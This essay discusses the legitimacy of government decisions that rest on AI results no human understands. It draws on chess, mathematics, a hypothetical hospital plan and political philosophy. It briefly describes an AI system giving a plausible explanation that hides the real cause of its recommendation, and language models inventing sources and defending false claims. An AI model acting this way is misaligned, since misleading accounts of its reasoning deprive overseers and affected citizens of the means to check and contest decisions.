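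The researchers did not know in advance what ideas to look for. They compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse ones it had considered, and looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers that were stronger along the preferred line, treating each as a candidate concept. They then tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples and apply it to new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Finally, they dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns in human games could account for them about as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games.

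Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations but no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
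| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The extra bishop move helps White, though it looks like a waste of time, because the pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, White would be lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four.

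This is encouraging, but the study was small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who tried both sets of puzzles without the lesson. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and that the lesson may have only primed the players to look for strange moves. The players also saw only concepts that a weaker network had been able to learn, so the study provides little evidence about whether people could learn the others. The researchers also could not say exactly what they had taught. They describe the concept in the bishop puzzle as using tactical threats to achieve long-term goals, but warn that this description may be incomplete.

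A study of a different chess program suggests that its best ideas may be the hardest to express in human terms. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which are responsible for the network's stronger play.

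### A counterexample reworked for people

Besides imitating good examples, mathematicians can look for a new argument that makes a machine's result less surprising. They did this within a day for the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about functions built from polynomials.

A polynomial map takes a point, such as (x, y, z), to another point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Some of these maps are reversible near every point, which means that anyone who knows roughly where they started can work out the exact starting point from where they ended up. The Jacobian conjecture was that any such map is also reversible as a whole, so no two starting points end up in the same place. On 20 July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, and people verified it by computer the same day. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*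 (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that he credited Akhil Mathew with suggesting the question and said that Anthropic's model Claude Fable had helped to find the map.

The three coordinates of F(x, y, z) are:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader can check by hand that F sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). To confirm that F is reversible near every point, the reader has to calculate its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches small volumes, and check that it is always −2. The determinant of a map of this degree could have over a thousand terms besides the constant, but here they all cancel.

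Terence Tao thought the counterexample looked like a "massive miracle". Others soon found a geometric explanation, and the day after the announcement Tao posted his own version, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. He used little algebraic geometry and tried to leave as little as possible looking like a miracle.

Tao starts by multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, any of which could have been L, so the multiplication cannot be reversed from the cubic alone. But someone who knows roughly what L and Q were, and that they have no root in common, can tell which root of the cubic came from L, because a small change in L and Q moves the roots only slightly. Once Tao has fixed the scale (since doubling L and halving Q gives the same cubic), that person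 can recover the exact pair.

This is the combination that the conjecture ruled out, but in too many dimensions. L and Q have five coefficients between them, and Tao imposes two conditions on these. One condition both fixes the scale and prevents L and Q from sharing a root. If he chooses the other well, the three-dimensional shape that remains is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Writing the multiplication in the coordinates of that space gives essentially the map above.

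The one fact Tao does not fully explain is that the shape is ordinary space. He proves it by calculation, but admits that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. Explanations of the same result can also differ in how much they cover. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen's *Jacobian Conjecture* uses some simple properties to explain which terms appear in the map, but not the numbers in front of them. Tao's construction also produces the numbers.

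The counterexample was much easier to explain than the Riemann hypothesis proof because it fits in three lines. Tao also discloses that he discussed the problem with an AI chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. Even so, he replaced a working calculation with an idea that a student could remember.

### A test for understanding

A reader might finish Tao's post wrongly believing that she understands the counterexample. With the hospital plan, the explanation itself could also be misleading.

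An AI system that can write fluent text can produce a plausible case for a plan without tracing the calculation behind it. Suppose the ministry asks its AI system why the doctor's ward has to close, and the system answers that the ward has few patients and a larger hospital is twenty minutes away. Both facts are true, and officials find the answer convincing, but the calculation may have singled out this ward because a software fault had deleted its weekend admissions from the records. The more plausible the answer is, the less likely anyone is to look for the fault.

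In mathematics, an explanation does not have to match the machine's own reasoning. Tao's argument establishes the result whether or not it describes how Claude found the map. The ministry's explanation for closing the ward is not enough by itself, because other small wards near large hospitals may be staying open. If they are, the stated reason cannot be the whole reason.

The ministry could test this by describing ten other towns to an official who has studied the explanation and asking her to predict which of them lose their wards under the plan. If the explanation gives the real reasons for the plan, she should do much better than a colleague who has not seen it. The ministry could also plant an error, such as removing a month of admissions from one hospital's records, then run the system again and ask her to work out what is wrong with the new plan. It should also record how confident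 she is, because an explanation can make her more confident without making her more accurate.

The same test works for Tao's post. A reader who has only checked the arithmetic knows three points that F sends to the same place, but not whether there is usually a fourth. A reader who has followed the argument can say that there are normally exactly three, because a cubic has three linear factors. If someone planted an error in the post by leaving out the condition that L and Q share no root, that reader should object that L and Q could then share one. In that case, nobody could tell after a small change which of the two nearby roots belonged to L, so the map would not be reversible even near that point.

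Both halves of the test are necessary. The grandmasters solved new puzzles, but they could have improved partly by learning to expect the roundabout moves AlphaZero tends to play. To find out whether a player knew why the bishop had to provoke the pawn, the researchers could have shown him the same queen sacrifice with the pawn still on its starting square and asked whether it worked.

The test also needs an answer key, which a proof assistant can supply in mathematics and a strong program can supply in chess. For the hospital plan, the ministry can rerun the system and compare its recommendations with the official's predictions, but this shows only whether she understands the system. She might predict every closure correctly even if the plan was bad for patients.

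### Always some years behind

In a one-page story in *Nature*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined what might happen to science if people could explain superior minds' results only after a long delay. The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has not received original research for 25 years. Genetically altered "metahumans" now make all the discoveries and share them directly from brain to brain. Human scientists spend their careers interpreting the results by deciphering translated papers, taking apart metahuman devices, or studying metahuman laboratories from a distance.

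Experiments have recently confirmed one scholar's reading of some publications on genetics, but the publications are ten years old. The editorial also expresses the hope that human researchers will notice uses for metahuman science that its inventors overlooked. But Deutsch's remedy is unavailable, because the gene therapy that creates a metahuman works only on an embryo. Parents who choose the therapy have to decide whether to let their child join a culture that will make the child incomprehensible to them, and almost no parents choose it anymore.

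The scientists in the story know of nothing that is permanently beyond human understanding. They might eventually explain every metahuman result and still never understand the ones in current use. They also have trouble checking those results independently, because the neutrino detector they use to study a metahuman laboratory is itself a metahuman device they cannot explain.

The story leaves out public decisions. Its humans live in an economy of abundance and do not compete with the metahumans, so they can tolerate being ten years behind. A government that acted on AI results every month could not tolerate that delay. Suppose it acted on 100 such results a year and its experts could work out the grounds for 20 of them. Somebody with enough time could explain any one of the results, but after ten years 800 would still be unexplained. Someone would have to decide which ones the experts looked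 at first, and might not put the doctor's ward near the top of the list.

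## The argument that legitimacy needs an expert who understands

Even if the hospital plan would save lives, the ministry may have no right to close the doctor's ward while nobody can explain why that ward has to go. One argument for this view has five steps:

1. A binding public decision is legitimate only if its grounds are open to the people it binds.
2. Technical grounds are open to them indirectly if human experts understand the grounds and answer for them in public.
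3. Technical grounds are open to them in no other way.
4. For some AI results, no human understands the grounds.
5. So binding decisions that rest on those results are not legitimate.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first four steps has to accept the last. Suppose no human understands why the plan closes this ward. Then no expert can understand the grounds and answer for them, and there is no other way to open technical grounds to the doctor. The closure is legitimate only if its grounds are open to her, so it is not legitimate.

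This reasoning doesn't use the claim that experts can make technical grounds open to everyone else. The purpose of that claim is to keep the demand for open grounds from also ruling out the flu vaccine.

The grounds include the reasoning behind the decision, so the doctor needs to know more than the ministry's goal. The argument depends on what people understand now, so its conclusion could be true of a closure in January but no longer true of that closure by June.

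### Whether a government owes people its grounds

Deliberative democrats think laws should come from public reasoning among citizens. According to *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, people who want to impose their will on you "must give reasons that are comprehensible to you", and you owe them the same.

Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, explains why this holds even for a majority that is right. Scientists can ignore a long-refuted view, but a majority cannot treat a minority's views this way, because it is about to force a law on people who have an equal right to make the laws. In Lafont's example, a mother who forbids her son to text while driving may be sure that his objections are worthless, but she still owes him a justification that takes them seriously, so that he can come to accept the rule and not merely obey it.

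Instrumentalists, who care only about results, think that a good enough decision needs no such justification. Chomanski (2022) supports a view close to this with a series of stories about Queen Oona, who tries people for crimes:

- Left to herself, Oona weighs the evidence, but she is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost.
- She begins to consult a sage, who says how likely it is that the defendant is guilty but never explains why. Independent auditors find that Oona's verdicts become more accurate.
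- With experience, Oona develops a knack for judging that she cannot put into words, and she becomes more accurate still.
- In another version, the auditors find that the sage would do better alone, so Oona defers whenever the two of them disagree. This makes her exactly as accurate as the knack did.

Chomanski expects people to welcome Oona's knack. If they do, he argues, they should also welcome her deference to the sage, since the verdicts are equally accurate and she cannot explain some of them in either case. Governments that defer to an opaque but accurate AI system would be in Oona's position. He adds that critics compare such systems with an ideal judge, while real judges often give reasons that did not influence their decisions. In one study he cites, judges setting bail said they considered a defendant's ties to the community, but in practice followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

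The stories make a good case that an opaque adviser can improve a ruler's decisions, but it does not follow that the adviser gives her the right to impose them. A junta does not gain the right to impose a tax law because the law is good. A criminal verdict is also an easy example, because the defendant either committed the crime or did not, and Chomanski's auditors can somehow find out which. They could not find out in this way whether a plan for hospital wards is the best one, because people disagree about what "best" means.

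The bail judges' misleading reasons at least gave defendants something to challenge. Tshilidzi Marwala's essay *Rational Opacity* (United Nations University, 2026) accepts that government has always been opaque, but argues that people can question, appeal and sometimes overturn a flawed human judgment. An algorithm that makes millions of decisions a day leaves them little chance to do so.

There are also general reasons to doubt that only results matter. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), points out that someone who cared only about results might approve of mistreating witnesses if it led to more accurate verdicts. An instrumentalist can answer that the witnesses' suffering is itself a bad result. But then it is hard to deny that it is also a bad result when the doctor loses her ward without an explanation.

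Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, gives a different reason. People disagree about what justice requires, and their limited experience biases their views of it, so they have an interest in living under institutions that they can see treat them as equals. Even if an autocrat happened to make only just decisions, people with no say in them would have good reason to think that their interests counted for less. This is a strong argument for letting the doctor see that the ministry gave her patients the same weight as everyone else's, but a weaker one for showing her every other part of the plan.

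A critic of the hospital plan could make a weaker demand. Chomanski distinguishes a strong comprehensibility condition, under which a decision has no legitimacy if people cannot understand it, from a weaker one. Under the weaker condition, people's inability to understand a decision is a prima facie reason (one that other reasons may outweigh) to think it is less legitimate. The five-step argument would then show only that the ministry has to justify relying on a plan that nobody understands, not that it has no right to close the ward.

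The weaker condition is easier to believe. People understand most decisions to some extent, and it would be odd if the right to impose a decision vanished once their understanding fell below a certain point. But learning that the ministry has a partial right to close her ward would not help the doctor much in deciding whether to comply or resist.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, doubts that opacity by itself makes a government illegitimate. He argues that opacity does so only because it leads governments to violate their duties to the public and the public's rights. Algorithms do not seem to have these duties in the relevant sense, so he concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force and that critics need a new basis for their objection.

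With the hospital plan, however, human officials impose the decision, and they do have duties. Suppose the law forbids the ministry to give some patients less weight because of their ethnicity, and entitles each town to a hearing before it loses a ward. If nobody understands the plan, officials may be unable to rule out discrimination and will have little to say at the hearing. The closure could then be illegitimate because the officials had failed in these duties. On this view, if they could fulfil all their duties without understanding the plan, its opacity would not make the closure illegitimate.

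Whether this is an alternative to the demand for open grounds depends on what duties officials have. If they have a duty to give people the reasons for any decision that binds them, an official who cannot explain the plan violates that duty every time she enforces it.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Other critics object that the five-step argument sets too low a standard for experts. If the doctor has a right to the grounds for a decision, it may not help her much that someone else understands them.

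Danaher develops this worry from an argument that the philosopher David Estlund set out in order to resist it:

1. There are standards for good outcomes that do not depend on how people reach a decision, and we should judge the legitimacy of decision-making by them.
2. In any society, some people know better than others which outcomes meet these standards.
3. If so, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate if those people have all or most of the authority.
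4. So decision-making is more likely to be legitimate if an elite with superior knowledge is in charge.

Estlund calls rule by such an elite "epistocracy". He thinks it is not legitimate, however much the elite knows, because a government must be able to justify its procedures to people with reasons they can access and understand. Danaher lists several ways experts can fail this test. They may know more than they can put into words, or be unable to explain their reasons to the public. People may also keep deferring to a group long after everyone has forgotten why it deserved deference.

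Danaher argues that governments may come to favour algorithms, as some people favour experts, because they seem to know best. He calls the result "algocracy", a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do within the system. He argues that decision-making is legitimate only if people can participate in it and comprehend it, and that growing reliance on algocratic systems threatens legitimacy by limiting both.

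Danaher illustrates how this can happen gradually with an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm stores each item wherever there is space. The workers know this makes the warehouse more efficient, but they cannot find anything without the software. He fears that governments will likewise start with systems people can follow and end up with ones nobody can.

Danaher argues that a government that respects its citizens as moral equals must let them examine and criticise the factors that a system relies on, though they need not master every detail. He rejects the view that they need to know only roughly what the system does, such as that it picks out likely tax evaders. By this standard, the ministry has not done enough if it tells the doctor only what goal it gave the system.

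A more important objection is that the programmers who design a system may understand it perfectly well. Danaher replies that a complex system can become too hard for even its designers to understand, especially once it interacts with many others. And if the designers do understand it, a government that cedes authority to them has only replaced algocracy with epistocracy. Giving judges power to review the system would not solve this, because they would have to ask experts how it worked and would seldom feel confident enough to contradict them.

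This reply also calls into question the legitimacy of relying on experts for the flu vaccine. Danaher admits that citizens already depend on experts, but he sees this as a compromise we should probably overcome if we can. He also observes that when computer scientists call a system interpretable, they often mean that trained colleagues can interpret it, which he considers insufficient for political purposes. So he would not accept that a decision is legitimate merely because experts understand its grounds and answer for them.

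Danaher believes that legitimacy depends on both procedures and results, so he weighs the loss of comprehension against benefits such as catching more tax evaders. He does not conclude that governments should give up opaque systems. In the most hopeful remedy he finds, the law would allow only systems that the ablest humans can understand, and drugs or other technologies would raise everyone else to their level. He is not optimistic about the second part.

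Chomanski illustrates Danaher's complaint about experts with the example of a town that must consult its residents before it changes a law. The town holds a meeting that anyone may attend, but people can get there only by helicopter, so it cannot seriously claim to have consulted everybody. In the same way, Chomanski argues, a government cannot call an algorithm comprehensible merely because people could understand it after years of expensive training. Poor people, whom such systems often target, are the least able to afford the training, and most voters have little incentive to get it because one vote rarely changes anything.

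The natural reply is that the residents could jointly send a representative. If she asks their questions at the meeting and reports back honestly, the town has partly consulted them, and experts who examine a vaccine trial do something similar for the public. The strength of this reply depends on how well the residents can control their representative. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* argues that even two popular ways of explaining algorithms to the public create a troubling dependence. The first is to disclose how the system works, and the second is to tell people what would have changed the result ("if you had earned twice as much, you would have got the loan"). Chomanski similarly argues that it takes technical skill to know whether a statement of the second kind is accurate.

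### Lafont on blind deference

Lafont is less hostile to experts than this might suggest, because she does not think that citizens must understand the technical side of a decision. Lafont (2020), in *A militant defence of democracy*, distinguishes three senses in which a person can defer blindly to someone else:

- Her deference is informationally blind if she knows nothing about the issue.
- It is reflectively blind if she has no reason at all to defer to this person rather than another.
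- It is politically blind if she has no reason to expect the decisions to match those she would make herself, given her own interests, values and aims, if she had the relevant information.

Lafont's main concern is politically blind deference, which she considers incompatible with self-government. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers in this way. Someone who accepts the flu vaccine without knowing any immunology does not necessarily do so, provided she has some reason to think that the regulators share her goals, such as less flu at an acceptable risk. In Lafont's view, citizens' ignorance of science does not make a decision illegitimate as long as the decision reflects their priorities. During the Covid-19 pandemic, epidemiologists and economists could describe the hard choices ahead, but it was for citizens to decide how much economic risk to take to save lives.

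Lafont holds that decisions are not legitimate just because they are likely to be correct. A voter might read Estlund and become convinced that majority voting is the method most likely to produce correct decisions. She would then have a reason to defer to the majority, but still no reason to expect its decisions to fit her values.

Lafont also denies that this voter could simply adopt the majority's decisions as her own. If she knows only that it is right to allow gene editing of human embryos, she does not know whether that is because it is harmless or because the benefits outweigh the risks, so she cannot tell which of her other beliefs she has to change.

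An AI system with a perfect record would leave citizens in much the same position, but a lot depends on what they asked it to do. Suppose parliament voted on how many extra minutes in an ambulance are acceptable in return for a shorter wait at the hospital, and the system only searched for the plan that scored best. If the doctor had reason to believe that the system followed this instruction, she would be deferring blindly on the calculation but not on the values. If the system also settled the trade-off, nobody could tell her whose values the plan reflected. Lafont's standard clearly rules out a plan for which the system settled the trade-off, but it might allow one for which parliament set the priorities.

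*Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy*, a response to Lafont's book on the subject, objects that people who defer to technical experts are not doing so blindly, since they can give reasons for it. Lafont's distinctions largely answer this objection. The fact that experts know more is a reason to consult them, but it does not show that they share the priorities of the people who consult them.

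Linares (2023), in *Democracia sin atajos*, objects that Lafont demands too much thought from ordinary citizens and overlooks the benefits of deferring to experts or suspending judgment. This objection has some force against her hope that citizens will make each decision their own, but less against the ban on politically blind deference, which requires only that citizens have some reason to expect a decision to reflect their values.

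### Christiano on aims and means

Christiano also leaves the values to citizens and the technical work to experts. He thinks citizens are "in the driver's seat" if they choose society's aims and how to trade them against one another, and everyone else faithfully pursues those aims. Citizens should choose the aims because there is no public standard for identifying moral experts, and any official ranking would favour some people's interests over others'. They can leave the means to specialists, since people with jobs and families have no time to master every science.

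The difficulty is to make sure that the specialists do as citizens wish. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, describes four mechanisms that Christiano relies on:

- Solidarity: citizens can trust experts who share their political and moral aims.
- Overlapping understanding: experts in neighbouring fields understand part of one another's work, so they can monitor its quality and honesty.
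- Competition: experts who support rival parties look for evidence and arguments that the others have ignored.
- Sanctions: experts who are incompetent or unfaithful lose trust, political support or their jobs.

Prijić-Samaržija agrees with most of this but objects that citizens who know nothing about the mechanisms would be trusting them blindly, however well the mechanisms worked. She wants citizens to have evidence that the experts and procedures deserve their trust, but she doesn't require them to understand the science.

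Christiano accepted the criticism. He had thought a society was democratic as long as it pursued its citizens' aims, whether or not they could tell. He now requires that citizens have a reasonable basis for confidence that it does, and that they can respond if they lose that confidence. He suggests that the four mechanisms can also provide this basis, because "alarm bells go off" when the science behind a party's policy falls well below the standards of its field.

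This is a good defence of the idea that experts can make technical grounds accessible to everyone else. It fits the flu vaccine case well, because a citizen who didn't understand the statistics could still learn that experts had raised doubts about the data. Danaher's complaint that this is only a compromise seems less serious if citizens choose the aims and have good evidence that the experts are pursuing them.

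But the same defence shows what citizens lose when no expert understands. No specialist in a neighbouring field understands even part of the reasoning behind the hospital plan. Experts from the opposition can criticise the ministry's goal, but they cannot find a mistake in an argument they cannot follow. Voters can punish the minister if deaths rise, but they won't know whether the plan or a bad winter caused the rise. And although the officials may want exactly what the doctor wants, they cannot tell her whether closing her ward is a good way to get it.

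Christiano's standard requires that officials faithfully pursue citizens' aims and that citizens have good reason to believe they do. It does not, however, mention understanding. In the cases he discusses, experts give citizens good reason by monitoring one another, but he does not argue that nothing else could.

### What an objection to the other steps must show

Someone who denies that only experts can open technical grounds to citizens has to name another way of doing so and show that it does for citizens what an expert's understanding would have done. Holst and Molander cite three functions of public deliberation: producing reasonably sound decisions, promoting mutual respect among citizens, and including them in a collective choice. Machine checks or a long record of success might show that a decision is sound, but an objector who relied on these would still have to explain how the doctor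 could challenge the closure and who would answer her. If he said that soundness was all she needed, he would be rejecting the demand for open grounds rather than meeting it in another way.

It is harder to deny that there are AI results whose grounds no human understands, since the Riemann hypothesis proof was one when Alpöge released it. But that proof was not used to make a binding decision, such as closing a hospital ward. A more promising objection is that governments do not base binding decisions on results of this kind, though one real case like the hospital plan would refute it. Defending this objection would require showing, for each apparent counterexample, that experts do understand the grounds officials rely on. Those grounds might be a trial of the system, as with a program that detects eye disease. In other cases, several experts might each understand one part of the grounds,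 and the objector would also have to argue that this divided understanding is good enough.

### Four positions

The answers to these questions lead to four positions, which differ over the vaccine as well as the hospital plan.

| Position | View of the argument | Flu vaccine | Hospital plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Citizens do not need open grounds, or something other than an expert can open them | Legitimate if it passes the relevant test | Legitimate if it passes the same test |
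| Legitimacy fails | Every step is true | Legitimate | Not legitimate |
| Legitimacy was already lacking | Citizens need open grounds, and experts cannot open them | Not legitimate | Not legitimate |
| Legitimacy is on hold | Every step is true, but someone may come to understand the grounds | Legitimate | Not legitimate until someone understands it |

Under Chomanski's weaker condition, "not legitimate" becomes "less legitimate, unless something makes up for it".

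A ministry might understand its plan perfectly and refuse to explain it. If the plan works, people who think that nothing changes because only results matter have to say, awkwardly, that this ministry has as much right to close the ward as one that answers every question. People who expect a substitute for the expert to let others examine the grounds for a decision avoid this problem, but they have to show that the substitute exists.

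The encryption software that uses Miller's method for recognising primes is a problem for those who think that legitimacy fails outright. Suppose a standards agency had relied on the Riemann hypothesis proof to approve the software the day after the proof was released, when programs had checked the proof but no human understood it. It is hard to believe that the agency would have had no right to do so. Anyone who agrees should doubt either that only experts can open technical grounds or that legitimacy always requires open grounds.

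Danaher comes closest to saying that legitimacy was already lacking, though he describes a compromise between values rather than an outright failure. This position gives the most weight to the citizen's own understanding, but it is a poor basis for objecting to AI in particular, because if the vaccine's approval was illegitimate too, the doctor has the same complaint against both decisions. Danaher answers that data-mining technologies may widen the gap between experts and citizens so far that the old compromise is no longer tolerable.

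The view that legitimacy is on hold works best for decisions that can wait. The standards agency could have postponed its approval until number theorists had explained the proof, with little harm to anyone. Closing a hospital ward would be harder to undo, because the nurses would soon find other jobs. If the ministry closed the ward in January and an expert worked out the reasons in June, the ministry would then have the right to keep it closed. But the doctor's patients would have spent five months travelling further for treatment because of a decision that nobody had the right to impose on them.

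## What checks can replace when no expert understands

The five-step argument against closing the hospital ward assumes that only experts who understand technical grounds can make those grounds accessible to the public. The most promising substitute for these experts is a check, a test that gives people good evidence for a result without showing them why it is true. Examples include running a proof assistant and counting how often a forecaster has been right. A check still needs an inspector, someone who knows what it tests and why passing it is good evidence but does not understand the grounds of the result.

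Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, gives a reason to think an inspector might be enough. An expert's reasoning is already opaque to almost everyone else, yet people who evacuate because a forecaster predicts a hurricane are acting responsibly. Ross suggests that people want transparency mainly as a sign that a process deserves trust. If so, governments could use opaque AI systems as long as they could show in some other way that the systems were trustworthy.

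Ross is right that the forecaster and the machine look much the same to the person leaving her home. But experts do more for the public than give correct answers. An expert who understands a result can also:

1. find errors in it;
2. answer new questions about it;
3. say where it stops applying;
4. disagree openly with other experts;
5. bear the blame if it turns out to be wrong.

A check can sometimes find errors better than an expert can. For example, Axiom's translation into Lean exposed a flaw that specialists had missed for 40 years in John Walter's argument about finite simple groups. But a check finds only the kind of error it tests for.

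New questions are harder for an inspector who knows only that a vaccine passed its trial than for an immunologist who understands how it works. If a parent asks whether a vaccine tested on adults would protect a child, the immunologist can reason from how the vaccine works, while the inspector has to wait for another trial.

She can say where a result stops applying only if somebody has written down its limits. The formal version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis specifies which functions it covers, so she can look them up. A list of correct forecasts does not include the conditions under which the forecasts will stop being correct.

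If inspectors don't know the reasons for closing a ward, they can argue about whether a check was strict enough but not about those reasons, which the doctor wants to hear people argue about.

A minister can always take the blame and resign, but it matters whether the person blamed could have done better. An immunologist who overlooks a side effect had the data in front of her, but an inspector could not have seen a mistake in grounds she did not understand. People can fairly blame the inspector only for choosing a poor check or carrying it out carelessly. Choosing and carrying out the check is still a real responsibility. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people who act on a computer's results cannot just assume they are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

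### Whether someone in the chain must understand

John Hardwig thought that a chain of people who rely on one another's word must end with someone who has the evidence. Many philosophers have held the related view that a speaker can pass on only what she knows. In *Learning from Words* (2008), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues against this related view with the example of Stella, a creationist teacher who thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. Stella does not believe that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and so does not know it, but her pupils come to know it when she teaches it to them.

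Stella got her lesson from biologists, who do know it, but in another of Lackey's examples the speaker has no such source. Bertha always lies about the wild animals she sees. A surgeon secretly alters her brain so that she also mistakes one animal for another, and the two faults cancel out. When a deer walks past, she thinks it is a horse, lies and says "deer". Her listeners can learn from her that there was a deer, although nobody before them in the chain knew it. The surgeon is in much the same position as an inspector, because he never saw the deer but knows why Bertha's reports are true.

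Tyler Burge defended a similar view of machines in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), against Thomas Tymoczko, who had argued that mathematicians who accept the four colour theorem are relying on an experiment. Burge held that people are entitled to accept an intelligible message that presents something as true, unless they have a reason to doubt it, because such messages normally come from a rational source. In his view, a mathematician can therefore know the theorem from a computer's output even if she cannot follow the calculation. She needs her eyes to read the output, but he held that what she sees is not part of her justification, just as her memory is not an extra premise in a long proof.

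Burge's default trust suited the computers of 1998 better than it suits language models. *Machine Advisors* (Špecián, 2024) describes how these models can invent court cases or academic papers while sounding just as confident, and may defend a false claim when questioned. Someone who knows this has a reason to doubt a model's output, so she needs a check before she can rely on it.

Lackey and Burge make it plausible that a person can know a conclusion even if nobody in the chain understands its grounds. But she would still lack other things that experts provide, such as explanations. If a pupil asks Stella why people have tailbones, Stella can look it up in a textbook written by biologists who understand the subject. No one understands why the ministry's plan closes the doctor's ward, so no one can write a textbook that explains it.

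Opaque AI also creates a problem for scientists who work together. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen argues that opaque AI applications have taken on a new role that does not fit the usual picture of science as a network of people who trust one another. Hardwig expected a colleague to be honest and to know the limits of her own competence, but it is unclear what it would mean to expect this of an image classifier.

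### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) try to explain how scientists can justifiably believe the results of simulations that they cannot follow. They start from Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's coffee, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck.

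Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. If a reliable simulation produces a result, a researcher is justified in believing it, even if she cannot survey the steps. Ordinary reliabilism does not require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add this requirement, because otherwise they could not explain why scientists go to so much trouble to test their simulations. They list four sources of evidence:

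- **Verification and validation.** Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation tests whether its results match the world.
- **Robustness.** Researchers see whether models with different structures give the same result.
- **History.** Some methods of building simulations have worked before, and others have failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether the results fall within a sensible range.

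Their example of robustness is a pair of flu simulations for Italy. One model represented individual people, and the other represented whole populations linked by travel. The two predicted nearly the same peak time, but the population model predicted an epidemic 5 to 10% larger.

This account explains well why people trust weather forecasts and many other computer results, but it is less helpful when no expert understands anything about the result. The flu researchers knew that their models disagreed about the size of the epidemic because the second model ignored the detailed pattern of who meets whom. If three AI systems all recommended closing the doctor's ward, officials could not tell whether the finding was robust or the systems had learned the same mistake from the same data.

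Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source of reliability on its own, but they admit that climate scientists depend on it heavily because there is too little data to validate their models fully. So where stronger checks are unavailable, people still rely on the experts those checks were supposed to replace.

The checks also need to be checked. A random-number generator that produces non-random numbers can ruin a simulation that passes every other test, so trust in the result depends on a chain of reliable processes. Durán and Formanek say they cannot answer the question of where this chain ends. A small program that people can read is a fairly satisfactory end to the chain for a Lean proof, but it is much harder to say where the chain ends for an AI system that learned from hospital records.

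Paul Humphreys, who defined epistemic opacity, raised a different objection. He argued that a process can be right nearly all the time and still not deserve trust, because a few of its errors are so serious. If a face-recognition program with an excellent record places an innocent person at the scene of a murder, the mistake hardly changes its error rate, but Humphreys thinks it should change our view of the program. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) tries to answer this objection.

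Durán also discusses the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996. The rocket reused software that had always worked on the Ariane 4. But the Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity was too large a number for the space the program had set aside for it. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket broke up and destroyed itself.

According to Durán, serious errors occur when one of the signs of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. He wants people to suspend or revise their trust in an algorithm when this happens, even if it has not yet made a serious error. In the Ariane case, engineers would have found the fault if they had formally verified the old software for the new rocket. Durán's view is a good answer to the claim that reliabilists can only count errors. But engineers could see that the old tests were no longer enough only if they knew how the new rocket's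 flight differed and why that mattered to the software. Durán has extended computational reliabilism from simulations to algorithms in general, and for some of these, nobody may know which differences matter.

### A plan with a certificate

The best kind of check for an inspector is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets her confirm a result without knowing how it was found.

Suppose the ministry has four emergency teams to divide between two hospitals. A team at the first hospital would treat 3,000 patients a year, and a team at the second would treat 2,000. The first hospital has room for only three teams. If x teams go to the first hospital and y to the second, the ministry wants to make

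3x + 2y

as large as possible, where x + y is at most 4 and x is at most 3. An AI system proposes x = 3 and y = 1, which gives 11, or 11,000 patients. To find out whether another plan could do better, double the first limit and add the second:

- 2x + 2y ≤ 8
- x ≤ 3
- so 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

No plan can treat more than 11,000 patients, regardless of how the system found its plan. The certificate is the two multipliers, 2 for the first limit and 1 for the second. Every problem of this type that has a best solution also has such multipliers, so the ministry could refuse to consider any plan that came without them.

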